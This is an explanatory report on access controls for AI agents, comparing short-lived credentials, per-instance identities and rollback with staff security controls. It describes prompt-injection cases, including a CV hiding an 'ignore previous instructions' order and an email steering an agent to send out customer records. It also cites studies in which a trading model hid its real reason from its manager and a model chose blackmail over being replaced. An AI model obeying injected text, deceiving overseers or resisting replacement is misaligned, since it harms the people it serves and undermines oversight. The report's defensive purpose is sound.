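# Short-lived credentials, per-instance permissions and automatic rollback for AI agents, compared with access controls for staff

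## Accounts, credentials and permissions

An AI agent is an AI model that chooses actions and uses tools to carry them out in other systems. It might read a mailbox, change a customer record, run code or place an order. Inside an organisation, it can do these things only if the access controls allow it. Access controls are the rules and mechanisms that determine which people and programs can take which actions. Most organisations wrote these rules for employees and for conventional programs that repeat the same task, and agents now work under them too.

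Three changes recur in proposals from security agencies, standards bodies and vendors: credentials that expire within minutes or hours, a separate identity and set of permissions for each running copy of an agent, and automatic reversal of an agent's actions. Employees would find some of these measures hard to work with, such as a password that expired every fifteen minutes. The proposals therefore also raise the question of whether agents should face stricter checks than people would tolerate.

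### Who is acting, and what the actor may do

Authentication establishes who is acting, and authorization decides what the actor may do. A hotel clerk authenticates a guest by checking their passport against their face and the booking. The clerk then authorizes the guest by setting a key card to open room 412 and the gym until noon on Friday. The guest can't open room 413, even though their passport is genuine.

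Computer systems also distinguish between an invalid credential and one that lacks the necessary permission. OAuth, a widely used standard, lets one program get limited access to another on somebody's behalf. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012) specifies one error for a request whose credential is expired, revoked or malformed, and another for a request whose credential is valid but doesn't permit what was requested.

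Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) point out in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources, that knowing which agent sent a request does not establish that the agent may perform that action for that person or that task. The distinction matters because much of what goes wrong with agents happens after authentication has succeeded.

A credential is anything an actor presents to prove who it is or what it may do, such as a password, cryptographic key, certificate or token. An application programming interface (API) is the set of requests that a service accepts from other software. Programs often use an API key, a long secret string that the service issues to a customer and that the customer's program sends with each request. API keys are easy to set up but also to misuse. In *Back to the Future*, a post on agents from the US National Institute of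 Standards and Technology (NIST), Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo note that an API key does not prove identity, since any person or program that obtains it can call the service. They add that a key typically gives access to the whole service, with no finer limits.

Tokens are usually easier to restrict than other credentials, because a server issues each one for a particular purpose and can give it an expiry time and a list of permitted actions. Most are still bearer tokens, which work for whoever holds them, as a hotel key card does. Google Cloud explains that if one application passes its Google Cloud access token to another, the second can use it just as the first could, and so can an attacker who finds a leaked copy. A sender-constrained token addresses this by working only together with a secret key held by the party it was issued to.

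A credential's scope is the set of actions and resources it permits. On the hotel card, the scope is room 412 and the gym. In software, a scope is often a short label such as "email.send" or "files.read". Surapani and colleagues observe that permission to send email does not specify which recipients are acceptable, what the message may contain or which task it should serve. An employee with the same permission infers those limits from common sense and a job description. Software lacks that background, so somebody has to write the limits down in a form that the mail server can check.

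Scope covers what a credential allows, but access can also be limited by time. Standing access stays in force even when no task needs it, like a master key that the caretaker takes home at weekends. With just-in-time access, a system grants permission when a task needs it and removes it afterwards.

All of this rests on an old rule called least privilege, which gives an actor only the access its work requires. NIST's entry for *least privilege* quotes a US government definition under which a system should restrict the privileges of users, "or processes acting on behalf of users", to the minimum necessary for their assigned tasks. The rule has therefore covered software for a long time, and applying it to agents requires no new principle. The difficulty is that somebody has to know in advance what an assigned task will involve to work out the minimum access.

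### A person's account and a service account

Most systems know two kinds of account.

A staff account belongs to a person, who signs in with a password, a passkey or a code from a phone. The account comes with a mailbox, a team and a place in the hierarchy. The organisation opens it when the employee joins, changes it when they move department, and closes it when they leave. Much of the vocabulary of digital identity assumes that the account holder is a person. NIST's *Glossary* for its current identity guidelines defines a "subject" as a natural person within those guidelines, although the term can generally also refer to a device or a piece of software.

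The second is a service account, which an application uses to act without a person present. A program that copies the sales database to a backup server at two each morning would have one. According to Google Cloud, service accounts have no password, cannot be used to sign in through a browser, and belong to an application or a machine rather than to an employee. They have no joining or leaving date that would prompt a review, so Google Cloud advises customers to manage the account and its application as one unit, and to disable the account when they retire the application.

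Google Cloud warns that service accounts often have more access than other accounts, and that they gain more as developers add features because people forget to remove access the application no longer needs. Some Google Cloud services create a default account that can read and modify everything in a project unless the customer's settings prevent this. The audit log records the service account's name but not the application's, so when several applications share an account, an investigator may not be able to tell which one made a change.

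Organisations have been able to live with these weaknesses for years partly because the program behind a service account is fixed. The two o'clock backup job has more access than it needs, but it only runs the backup. The extra access can do harm only if an attacker steals the credential or alters the program.

### Why an agent fits neither

According to Surapani and colleagues, a conventional service account runs a stable program against predefined resources, while an agent turns a goal into a series of calls, choosing tools as it goes and using the results of one call to shape the next. Fisher and Galluzzo add that agents may try several paths to a goal, and that an agent with broad access may use tools or data that nobody expected it to touch, which can lead to damage such as deleted datasets and codebases. They warn that even an agent under tight limits may come across an orphaned credential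 and use it to gain further access.

Least privilege is hard to apply to some agents. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a NIST concept paper, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask the public how to establish it for an agent whose required actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed". An administrator can read the backup job's program and list what it needs, but would have to guess for an agent asked to find out why last month's invoices don't add up. The agent will stop halfway if the administrator grants too little access, and will have standing access to systems the task never involves if they grant too much.

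An employee works in one place and does roughly one thing at a time. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) note in *AI Identity* that the same agent configuration may run as thousands of simultaneous instances (an instance is one running copy, started for one task or session). They also stress that the same model can produce different outputs from the same input, so a credential that correctly identifies an agent cannot guarantee what the agent will do. Two instances that share an account may behave quite differently, and the log will list both under one name.

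Instances also come and go quickly. Microsoft's *What are agent identities*, documentation for a product that gives agents their own kind of account, says that an agent might exist for minutes during one task, or that a workflow might create and destroy agents thousands of times a day. Microsoft is promoting its product, but existing accounts are a poor fit for such instances regardless. Application accounts are designed for stable, long-lived software with a known owner, and people's accounts for someone who can answer a prompt on a phone. An instance that lasts four minutes meets neither set of requirements, and the permissions set up for it can easily outlive it.

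Many organisations nevertheless run agents on accounts they already had. Otsuka and colleagues cite figures that 21.9% of organisations treat agents as independent identities, while 45.6% run them on shared API keys; others let agents inherit an employee's credentials. Those figures are second-hand, but Fisher and Galluzzo likewise describe people giving agents their personal and work logins because it is the quickest way to get started. An agent on an employee's login can do everything the employee can, and its actions are recorded as the employee's own. With a shared key, it may not be possible to trace actions to anyone in particular.

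Otsuka and colleagues argue that designers cannot get agent identity by extending the systems built for people and must start from first principles. Fisher and Galluzzo disagree. They think most of the trouble comes from old bad habits and that existing standards already supply the starting point. The two positions are closer than they sound, because Otsuka and colleagues rate the current tools for authenticating running software as ready for production. They find authorization lacking, above all where one agent passes work to another and authority passes along the chain. On that evidence, identifying which piece of software is calling is largely a solved problem, but there is still no adequate way to determine what it should be allowed to do.

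### Text that gives orders

Text that an agent reads can change what the agent does, a property with no close equivalent in a service account. Attackers can exploit this through prompt injection, which means placing instructions in material that an AI model will process, so that the model follows them as if they came from its operator.

David C gives an example from recruitment in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. A company asks a model to score whether each CV meets a job's requirements. One candidate hides text in their CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview. The candidate never had access to the company's system, but the company's own software passed the hidden instruction to the model.

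David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, compares this with SQL injection, an older attack in which somebody types database commands into a field on a web page. Programmers can fully prevent SQL injection because a database can keep commands and data strictly separate. A language model can't do this, because it receives the operator's request and the candidate's CV as a single stream of text and predicts what comes next. Developers can make a successful attack less likely by training the model to give priority to its operator's instructions or by marking off untrusted passages. In December 2025, David C thought there was a good chance that no measure would ever remove the risk entirely.

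If that is right, filtering what an agent reads will not be enough, and limits on what it can do must provide much of the protection. David C advises designers to assume that the worst case is an attacker with direct use of every tool the agent has. He also passes on a rule of thumb that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. An agent that reads email from strangers would then have only the access that the organisation would give to a stranger. The rule is attractively simple but restrictive, since reading strangers' email and acting on it is the job many people want an agent to do.

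Prompt injection also shows why authentication offers little protection here. Suppose an agent that answers customers' questions can read customer records and send email. A message arrives with hidden instructions to send the records to an outside address. If the agent complies, the mail server receives a genuine, unexpired credential with permission to send email, so every check passes. Surapani and colleagues therefore treat prompt injection as a way to bypass authorization, and conclude that a model's choice of action should be an input to the authorization decision and never the decision itself. A component outside the model has to judge whether the action, including its recipient and content, falls within what a person delegated.

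The attacker can also be an insider. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly by six agencies from five countries, describes a hypothetical agent that installs software patches and can write anywhere in the file system. An employee outside the privileged IT group asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, deleting logs that the employee had no permission to delete but the agent did. Security engineers call this pattern a confused deputy, in which a trusted intermediary uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it.

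### Three controls and three questions

A short-lived credential stops working minutes or hours after it is issued, even if nobody remembers to revoke it.

With separate identities and permissions, each instance of an agent uses its own credentials. An administrator can therefore see exactly which instance holds access, and can trace or cut off one without affecting the others.

Automatic rollback returns a system to an earlier state, either by restoring a saved copy or by reversing the agent's actions one at a time. It covers only changes that can be undone.

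The six agencies recommend something close to each of these. They explicitly advise organisations to replace long-lived secrets with credentials that expire when the job is complete. They also want developers to build each agent as a distinct actor with its own keys or certificates, but this leaves unclear whether each copy of an agent needs its own identity. A few months earlier, Booth and colleagues asked whether the information that identifies an agent should be fixed or should last only as long as a task, and left the question open. For rollback, the agencies recommend a way to return a system to "known-good agent behaviours" when it becomes unpredictable. This repairs the agent but does not cover the records it has already changed. Elsewhere, the agencies list reversing a finished task as one of several points at which people should be able to step in.

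An organisation still needs least privilege to limit what an agent may do, because none of the three controls sets that scope. The customer-service agent could hold a five-minute credential under its own identity and still send out the records in the first ten seconds, and rollback cannot retrieve an email that somebody has read. But least privilege depends on predicting what a task will need, and for agents the prediction is often poor. The three controls require less foresight, because an organisation can end access on a timer, tell one instance from another and keep a saved copy of its data without knowing which steps the agent will choose.

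## How controls on staff work and what they assume

Employers can't predict everything a new employee will do either, so they use checks that begin before the first day of work and continue after the last. Several of these checks depend on facts about people that seem too obvious to write down, for instance that nobody can read forty thousand files in an hour.

Suppose a company hires Dana to pay its suppliers' invoices. The company follows NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue of protective measures that US agencies use to comply with federal law. NIST issued the current release in August 2025. Organizations that apply the catalogue set most of the numbers themselves. For example, a company must disable a departing employee's account within an "organization-defined time period", so a limit of an hour or a week would comply.

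### Before Dana gets access

Before looking at candidates, an employer rates the job by how much damage someone in it could do. The rating determines how thorough the background check will be. NIST requires the check before the employee gets access, and further checks later under conditions the employer chooses. According to *How Personnel Security can Inform the New World of AI Insider Risk* (Martin and Mercer, 2025), checks usually cover identity documents, criminal records, and education and work history, and may also cover debts and dubious associates.

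The background check keeps out people whose record already shows a problem. It works because schools, courts and former employers hold records of Dana's past, and her past is some guide, though an imperfect one, to what she will do next. Martin and Mercer define an insider as a person who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways. They report that most known insiders turned harmful only after joining, so a check before hiring would probably have missed them.

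Dana then learns the rules and signs agreements on confidentiality, acceptable use and conflicts of interest. NIST requires her to sign before she gets access, and again when the agreements change. On a US government system, a banner would also warn her at each sign-in that the agency may record what she does and that misuse carries criminal and civil penalties. NIST requires the banner only where a human signs in. Training and agreements prevent honest mistakes and make it hard for Dana to claim later that she didn't know the rules. These controls rest on the assumptions that she can apply a general rule to a case it doesn't mention, and that her promise makes some difference to her.

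Under role-based access, the company defines what a payments clerk may do, and Dana gets those permissions when she becomes one. This prevents a build-up of individually granted permissions that no administrator can track, but NIST warns that it adds risk when a role carries more access than the person needs. Companies tolerate some excess access because Dana knows roughly which records she should open and can open only so many in a day.

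### Signing in and staying signed in

NIST's *Authentication Assurance Levels* sets out three levels of strictness for signing in. At the middle level, Dana must prove her identity in two different ways, such as a password and a device she carries, or a device that unlocks with her fingerprint. A thief who has only her password therefore can't get in. Federal agencies must also make their staff use methods that resist phishing, in which an attacker lures somebody into signing in to a fake site. These methods assume that Dana has a body, so she can carry a device or scan a finger.

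It also relies on her patience. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) describes attackers who send one sign-in request after another until the person approves one to stop the annoyance. NIST therefore no longer accepts a method in which people compare two codes and tap "approve", and instead requires them to transfer the code from one device to the other.

The password rules also take human behaviour into account. Dana's password needs at least 15 characters if she uses it alone and at least eight if she combines it with a second factor. NIST forbids organisations to make people change passwords periodically, but requires them to force a change when there is evidence that a password has been compromised. In an earlier edition, NIST only advised against periodic changes. Its FAQ on that edition explained that people choose weaker passwords when they expect to change them soon, and then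 often alter the old one slightly, for example by raising a number at the end. Frequent replacement doesn't weaken tokens that a server generates at random, so the ban on periodic changes is no argument against short-lived credentials for agents.

Once Dana has signed in, a session keeps her signed in. NIST recommends that a session last no more than 30 days at the lowest level and 24 hours at the middle level, and it requires a maximum of 12 hours at the highest. It also recommends ending a session after an hour without activity at the middle level and after 15 minutes at the highest. An earlier version of the guidelines, which appears in OpenID Foundation Japan's *Authenticator Assurance Levels*, was stricter at the middle level, where people had to sign in again every 12 hours and after 30 minutes without activity.

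According to NIST's *Session Management*, repeated sign-in confirms that the person hasn't walked away without logging out. NIST prefers sessions to constant requests for credentials because people find ways around the requests. It also warns that an access token doesn't show that its user is present, and that the token may remain valid long after the user has left. If an employee lets an agent act for her and then goes home, the end of her session may not stop the agent.

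### While the job lasts

The company watches for unusual use of Dana's account, such as a sign-in at three in the morning from another country. NIST says this monitoring can reveal an attack in progress or misconduct by an employee, but can also expose private facts about the employee. It assumes that people have regular habits and that they act slowly, since an alert is most useful if somebody can read it before the damage is complete.

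Dana's access tends to grow because nobody cancels her old permissions after she covers for a colleague in purchasing or moves to another team. Martin and Mercer call this privilege creep. NIST requires a review of her access when she transfers, and periodic reviews of whether people in given roles still need their privileges. Reviewing access every few months assumes that needs also change over months, and that a manager knows what work Dana does.

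At the company, Dana enters a payment and her colleague Sam releases it. This separation of duties prevents anyone from completing a fraud alone. NIST also wants different staff to administer access and the audit logs. A stricter version, dual authorization, requires two people to approve a single command. NIST suggests rotating the approvers to make collusion harder, and tells organisations to consider the risk of delay when safety depends on an immediate response.

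The two-person rule is less common in official requirements than its reputation suggests. FedRAMP, the US programme that vets cloud services for government use, sorts its requirements into classes, of which D is the most demanding. FedRAMP's *Rev5 Control Guidance* assigns separation of duties to classes C and D, but its *Access Control (AC)* does not assign dual authorization, another name for the two-person rule, to any class. Both controls assume that Sam is a separate person who may notice what Dana missed and has his own career to lose, so Dana takes a risk just by asking him to join in a fraud.

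The threat of punishment backs up all of these controls. For classes B, C and D, FedRAMP's *Personnel Security (PS)* includes a formal process for sanctioning staff who break security rules. Sanctions deter Dana from misconduct only if she has something to lose and believes the company might catch her.

When Dana leaves, the company disables her access, revokes her credentials, collects her keys and badge, and reminds her in an exit interview of what she must keep confidential. NIST advises employers in certain situations to consider disabling an account before telling its owner that they are losing their job. It also notes that in large organisations the people who need to act on a departure may hear about it late or never, and suggests automatic notices. Prompt removal stops a former employee from getting back in through a forgotten account. It works only if the company knows when Dana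 is leaving and can trace all of her access back to her.

### What carries over to AI

Martin and Mercer replace "person" with "entity" in their definition of an insider and find that it then fits AI. They divide personnel security into measures before access, measures after access, and foundations such as governance and culture, and use the same division for AI. Before access, an organisation could read a model card, in which the developer describes a model's purpose and test results, much as it reads a CV. It could also use tests of honesty and reasoning. After access, the software that flags unusual behaviour by staff or stops sensitive data from leaving the organisation could monitor agents too. Privilege creep also applies to AI, since a system might persuade a manager that it can't do its job without more access.

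They are clear that these are analogies. None of the usual pre-employment checks maps directly onto an AI system. It has no criminal record, though they can imagine a body such as the UK AI Security Institute keeping one. It has no debts or criminal friends, and the nearest thing to a bad influence may be corrupt training data. Current AI systems don't depend on social ties for their wellbeing and survival as people do, even when assigned to a team. It is unclear whether an AI system can be meaningfully accountable, and there is no agreement on who should answer for it instead. They also note that most AI systems can't act directly on physical objects, but expect robots to narrow that gap quickly.

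Martin and Mercer don't test any of the measures they propose. They also concede that the evidence for many staff controls is limited, and that there is nothing like the century of research on human behaviour for AI. A staff control that doesn't suit agents may not have worked well on staff either.

### Time to notice

If Dana wanted to steal the supplier records, she would probably need several evenings, and somebody might notice. Martin and Mercer expect AI insiders to work faster and, on average, to have access to far more information, because organisations deploy AI to process large volumes of data. They add that an AI insider may be harder to detect, partly because its training data may include every known insider case.

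Alerts for activity at odd hours or from unusual locations are of little use with an agent that works around the clock and has no usual location. Periodic reviews are also poorly suited to short-lived instances, which are gone long before anyone checks their access.

Monitoring can also run at machine speed. A system could pause an agent after fifty record lookups in a minute, without waiting for anyone to read an alert. But the organisation has to decide in advance how many lookups are too many, and a legitimate month-end task may look much like theft. With Dana, a supervisor often has time to ask what she is doing.

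### Something to lose

An agent has no salary, professional licence or liberty to lose. Martin and Mercer describe an experiment in which a language model that traded shares received an insider tip. Its instructions indicated that management disapproved of insider trading, but the model traded on the tip anyway and consistently hid the real reason when it reported to its manager. Most people would infer that they had better do what management wants, but the model's behaviour showed no sign of that inference.

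In another test they cite, a model that had to choose between blackmailing its user and accepting its own replacement chose blackmail. They call the test contrived because the researchers gave the model survival-like objectives and denied it ethical options. The result is still some evidence against using the threat of replacement to discipline agents.

Martin and Mercer have changed their view of the motives behind such behaviour. In January 2025, they reported in the RUSI commentary *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI* that researchers had found some models capable of scheming. By October, they argued that misleading output does not signify scheming, because language models lack consciousness in the human sense. Designers of access controls don't need to settle this question, since the trading model's manager receives a false explanation either way.

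Deterrence can still work on the people around an agent. Martin and Mercer suggest persuading outside attackers that any attempt to plant or manipulate an AI insider will fail and become public. An organisation can also make a named employee answerable for each agent. Fear of losing their job gives that employee a reason to set the agent's limits carefully, but it does not restrain the agent once it is running.

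### One body and one history

A second factor adds little if an agent's software both stores the password and generates the code, because an attacker who takes over the software gets both. A better substitute is a private key that can't leave the hardware that holds it, which NIST already requires for people at its highest authentication level. The key ties the agent to a machine, though several instances on that machine may share the key.

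Session time limits for staff guard against people leaving a logged-in computer unattended, which an agent doesn't do. There are other reasons to make an agent's access expire, mainly to limit what a thief can do with a stolen credential and to end access when the task ends. NIST's 24-hour limit for people therefore doesn't indicate how long an agent's credential should last. In class D, FedRAMP also limits how many sessions one account can have open at once. A low limit makes sense for Dana, but it would stop the company from running a thousand instances of an agent on one account.

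Dana is also the same person from one day to the next, whereas a supplier may replace the model behind an agent overnight without the account name changing. Developers may also gradually edit an agent's instructions until it behaves differently, which Martin and Mercer call "prompt-rot". They warn of additional risk if an upgraded system gets less scrutiny than the original did. Repeating the tests whenever the model, its instructions or its tools change would be the equivalent of rescreening Dana.

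Agents are easier to screen in one respect. Martin and Mercer point out that language models are endlessly patient and that testers can run many automated trials very quickly. Job applicants would not tolerate that much testing. However, the results cover only the situations the testers thought of, and an attacker who hides instructions in a document is looking for a situation they missed.

### A second pair of eyes

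Suppose the company replaces both Dana and Sam with instances of the same model, one to enter payments and one to release them. If hidden text in a false invoice fools the first instance, it may well fool the second, because both have the same training and weaknesses. The two don't need to collude for the payment to go through. Separate permissions still help, because the first instance can't release the money itself and the attack has to succeed twice, though the second success may take little extra effort.

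Martin and Mercer recommend having models from different vendors check each other's output, which they compare to colleagues noticing when something is wrong. This is better than using two copies of one model, but the models are only partly independent. The same article reports that nearly all mainstream models tend to be sycophantic, telling users what they want to hear, so models from different vendors can be wrong in the same way.

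A safer second check on a large payment would be review by a person, which would take some time and attention, or a fixed rule that does not depend on interpreting prose. For example, the payment system could refuse any transfer to a bank account that differs from the one on file for that supplier. A persuasive invoice would not affect this rule. Changing the account on file would defeat it, so the agent that enters payments must not be able to edit the file.

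### Staff controls and their nearest substitutes

Role-based access comes through the comparison better than most staff controls, although people disagree about whether an agent should start with an employee's permissions.

| Staff control | What it assumes about people | Does this hold for an agent? | Nearest substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background check | One recorded past, which is some guide to future conduct | Partly: a model has test results, but its supplier can replace it overnight | Tests before deployment and after every change of model, instructions or tools |
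| Training and signed agreements | A person understands the rules, extends them to new cases and cares about a promise | Unreliably: an agent can follow written rules, but hidden text may override them | Written instructions, with limits that software outside the model enforces |
| Role-based access | Jobs are stable, and judgement and slowness limit the misuse of spare access | Partly: it suits narrow, repeated tasks | Permissions for a single task |
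| Second factor at sign-in | A body that can carry a device or touch a sensor | No | A private key that can't leave its hardware |
| Session limits | People walk away from their screens | No | Credentials that expire with the task |
| Monitoring for unusual use | Regular habits, and actions slow enough for somebody to step in | Rarely | Automatic limits on the rate and type of action |
| Periodic access review | Needs change over months, and a manager knows the job | No, for short-lived instances | Permissions that lapse unless somebody renews them |
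| Second person's sign-off | Two people with separate judgement, each with something to lose | No, if both are copies of one model | A human approver, a fixed rule or, less reliably, another vendor's model |
| Sanctions | Fear of dismissal or prosecution | No | A named employee who answers for the agent, and fast revocation |
| Removal of access on leaving | A known leaving date, and access that leads back to one person | No, unless somebody registers each instance | Automatic expiry, and a register of running instances and their owners |

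## Credentials that expire

A server refuses a credential once its expiry time has passed, so nobody has to remember to cancel it. This makes expiry the simplest of the three controls to run. A fifteen-minute lifetime makes a token that leaked last month useless, but a thief who copied one a minute ago can still use it until it expires.

### From request to expiry

Suppose a company starts an agent every morning to match the previous day's invoices against its orders, a job that takes about ten minutes. In *AI Agent Identity Is Being Solved Backwards*, a post on the website of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, Artis (2026) describes how such an agent could get access. The program that starts the agent sends a request to a credential broker, the service that checks an instance's identity and issues its short-lived credentials. The request lists what the agent needs, in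 this case permission to read two databases.

The broker then needs proof that the request concerns the company's own agent. A password would still leave the agent with a secret to store. *From Persistent to Ephemeral*, a post on agent identity from the blog Unmitigated Risk, recommends attestation, a signed statement from the hardware or cloud platform about which code is running and where. The broker checks the signature and looks up what the company's rules allow that code to do there. In the post's example, an agent with the right evidence may sign documents and read a calendar for 30 minutes.

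If the evidence is good, the broker issues a signed token containing the agent's identity, its scope and an expiry time. The signature prevents anybody from altering these details. Artis suggests a default lifetime of five minutes. The agent sends the token with each request, and the database server checks the signature, the scope and the clock. The server doesn't have to contact the broker, which keeps requests fast but means that it will accept a cancelled token until the token expires.

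The invoice agent is only half done when its token expires after five minutes, so it has to renew the token shortly before then. Under Artis's rules, a renewed token keeps the same identity and cannot carry wider permissions than the old one. The broker logs each renewal and refuses further ones after a set number. Once the agent finishes and stops renewing, its last token expires within five minutes, which makes any copy left in a log file useless.

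### Why expiry can replace revocation

Revoking a credential means cancelling it before it expires. An issuer can easily mark a credential as cancelled in its own records, but the servers that accept the credential also need that information. They can check every request with the issuer, which is slow and fails whenever the issuer does, or they can use a list of cancelled credentials that may be out of date. Expiry avoids this problem because the credential itself contains its end time.

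Kerberos, a sign-in system that the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built for its campus network in the 1980s, already used credentials that expire. A user typed a password once and received a ticket that usually lasted about eight hours. The user's computer used it to get tickets for the mail server, the file server and other services. Each server could check a ticket without contacting Kerberos, and a forgotten ticket no longer worked by the next day.

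A certificate is a signed statement that ties a cryptographic key to a name or a permission. In the 1990s, issuers commonly cancelled certificates by publishing revocation lists, perhaps once a week, and anyone who relied on a certificate had to download the latest list. In 1998 the cryptographer Ronald Rivest argued in *Can We Eliminate Certificate Revocation Lists?* that the party accepting a certificate, rather than the issuer, should decide how recent the evidence has to be, because the accepting party bears the loss if the certificate is out of date. An electronic badge reader outside a sensitive room may need proof of employment that is at most a day old, which a weekly list can't provide.

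Rivest argued that the simplest proof of freshness is a recently issued certificate, since an employee fired yesterday can't get one today. The ordinary certificate of the time was good until its expiry date unless the accepting party heard otherwise, which he called "not a very useful statement". He preferred a certificate that was good until it expired, with no exceptions, as long as the issuer kept the period reasonably short. Because an issuer might be tempted to make the period too long and leave the accepting party with the risk, he also proposed a certificate that was guaranteed for one period and only probably good for the next. During the second period, a careful party could demand a newer certificate, and a party with little at stake could accept the one it had.

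In *Certificate Revocation and Certificate Update*, Naor and Nissim (1998) considered certificates that issuers never revoke but reissue frequently for short terms. They devised a scheme in which a single message updates every certificate.

Large cloud services now work much as Rivest wanted. According to Google Cloud's *Token types*, nobody can revoke a service account's access token or an agent identity token once Google has issued it. Amazon Web Services (AWS) has the same limit, according to its *Permissions for temporary security credentials*, but it checks the permissions behind a credential at each request, so an administrator can leave the credential valid and remove everything it allows. AWS's *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials* gives a policy that refuses any session issued before a chosen time. This is close to Rivest's freshness rule, except that the administrator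 tightens it after an incident. The policy also cuts off every legitimate session that started earlier under the same role, and those agents must get new credentials to continue.

Artis reserves explicit revocation for emergencies, aiming for the cancellation to reach every server in under 30 seconds, and otherwise lets credentials expire. That seems a sensible division for agents. Thirty seconds is shorter than any credential lifetime in common use, but revocation helps only if somebody notices the theft, and most forgotten credentials go unnoticed.

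### Lifetimes in current systems

Cloud providers chose most of their credential lifetimes with conventional software in mind. The table also includes SPIRE, open-source software that issues identities to programs under the SPIFFE standard. The SPIRE lifetimes come from SPIFFE's *SPIRE Server Configuration Reference*, and those for AWS roles come from AWS's *Methods to assume a role*.

| Credential | Shortest | Default | Longest |
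|---|---|---|---|
| AWS role session | 15 minutes | 1 hour | 12 hours, if the role's settings allow it |
| Google Cloud service account access token | 5 minutes | 1 hour | 12 hours, if the organisation's policy allows it |
| SPIRE certificate | Administrator's choice | 1 hour | Administrator's choice |
| SPIRE token | Administrator's choice | 5 minutes | Administrator's choice |

Google's newer tokens for agent identities also last an hour by default. If an agent finishes its task in two minutes, its token keeps working for another 58 unless the developers chose a shorter lifetime. The shortest role session AWS allows is 15 minutes. Administrators can use another AWS operation to give outside users temporary credentials, which last 12 hours by default and up to 36 hours on request.

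AWS has a stricter limit for role chaining, where a program uses one role's credentials to take on a second role. The new credentials last an hour at most, even if the second role's settings allow longer.

### Keys that nobody replaces

Many agents still run on API keys with no expiry date, and owners often fail to revoke keys that leak. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) covers passwords, keys and tokens that developers have left in code and other shared files. GitGuardian sells software that finds such secrets, so it benefits if the problem looks large, but its test is simple. In January 2026 it retested leaked secrets that it had confirmed as working in 2022, and over 64% still worked, down from nearly 70% a year earlier.

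GitGuardian reports that 66% of secrets leaked in 2023 still work, as do 70% of those leaked in 2024 and 77% of those leaked in 2025. It also counted about 28.6 million new secrets in public code on GitHub in 2025, up from about 21 million in 2024.

Agents are adding to the number of leaked credentials. GitGuardian found 24,008 different secrets in public configuration files for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting AI models to tools, and 2,117 of them worked when found. It partly blames setup guides, some of which show readers how to put an API key directly in the file. Fisher and Galluzzo of NIST note that many organisations run short-lived agents, but not all of them realise that the agents' credentials should be equally short-lived.

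Owners often leave a key active even when they know it has leaked. In *Keys on Doormats*, Demir, Vekaria and colleagues (2026) searched about 10 million websites and found 1,748 working keys for 14 services, including cloud platforms and payment companies. The keys had been public for 12 months on average. One gave access to several cloud services at a bank that regulators consider important to the whole financial system.

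Demir and colleagues then emailed the sites' owners and checked the keys every day for two weeks. The number of visible keys fell by half, from 1,405 to 706. But taking a key off a page doesn't disable copies that others have already made, and the number of keys that still worked fell by only 26%, from 1,175 to 865. The two counts start from different totals, probably because some services blocked the researchers' checks. On day 172, 660 keys still worked, more than half of those that had worked at the start.

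Fear of breaking something explains much of this. According to GitGuardian, the same key may sit in build systems, several code repositories and files that suppliers use, and any copy the owner overlooks will stop working when the key changes. Even GitHub (2024) caused several service disruptions in late December 2023 when it replaced credentials across its production systems. With a short lifetime, owners can't put off the replacement, and software that has to fetch a new credential every hour must handle the change routinely. If it can't, its developers find out on the first day rather than in an emergency years later.

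Certificates give some idea of how much expiry helps. GitGuardian and Google matched one million leaked private keys against public records of website certificates. About 4.5% of the keys belonged to a trusted certificate, and half of those had a valid certificate when they leaked. By September 2025, only 2,600 of the certificates were still valid. Most API keys from 2022 kept working for years, while most of these certificates did not, and expiry is the most likely reason for the difference. The comparison isn't exact, because the leaks happened in different years and an issuer can also revoke a certificate.

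### The arithmetic of a leaked token

The benefit of a short lifetime depends on how long an attacker takes to find a leaked token. Assume that the token leaks as soon as the broker issues it, that an attacker eventually finds it, and that the chance of discovery is the same in every minute until then. If T is the token's lifetime and m is the average delay between leak and discovery, the chance that the attacker finds the token while it still works is 1 − e^(−T/m), where e is about 2.718.

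| Average delay before discovery | 5-minute token | 15-minute token | 1-hour token | 12-hour token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 63% | 95% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 1 hour | 8% | 22% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 1 day | 0.3% | 1% | 4% | 39% |

If somebody finds a leaked token after an average delay of a day, a one-hour token still works about 4% of the time and a fifteen-minute token about 1% of the time. If the delay is months, as with the keys that Demir and colleagues found, the chance is close to zero for every lifetime in the table. Most of the protection against old leaks therefore comes from having any expiry at all, and shortening the lifetime from an hour to fifteen minutes adds little.

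Shorter lifetimes do much less to stop live theft. If an attacker takes five minutes on average to start using a stolen token, cutting its lifetime from an hour to fifteen minutes reduces the chance of success only from near certainty to 95%. Under the same assumptions, the attacker's average period of use falls from 55 minutes to about ten, but ten minutes may still be enough to read a whole customer database.

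A token can also leak partway through its life, which helps the defender a little. If the leak is equally likely at any moment, the 95% for a fifteen-minute token falls to about 68%.

Help Net Security's *The shocking speed of AWS key exploitation* (2024) reports a test of how quickly attackers use exposed AWS keys. Researchers left working keys in public places. Attackers used the ones on GitHub and Docker Hub, a site for packaged software, within minutes. They took several hours to use keys on the text-sharing site Pastebin, and one to five days to use those on GitLab, Reddit and several other sites. Nobody used the keys on npm, a large library of JavaScript packages.

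Codatus' *Who's watching private repos turn public?* (2026) describes a similar test with 75 AWS keys in GitHub repositories that the company switched from private to public. Codatus was about to launch a product that warns customers of such changes. The first outsider tried a key after six minutes, and most first visits came around minute eight. Some visitors kept using keys after Codatus made the repositories private again. GitHub's scanner reported the keys to AWS, which restricted them automatically, but only after four and a half to nine hours, long after a one-hour credential would have expired.

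The six-minute gap shows a weakness in the formula, which treats discovery as equally likely in every minute. Scanners apparently need a few minutes to notice a new repository. With an average delay of eight minutes, the formula gives a five-minute token a 46% chance of being found by an attacker before it expires, but in the Codatus test such a token would have expired before anyone found it.

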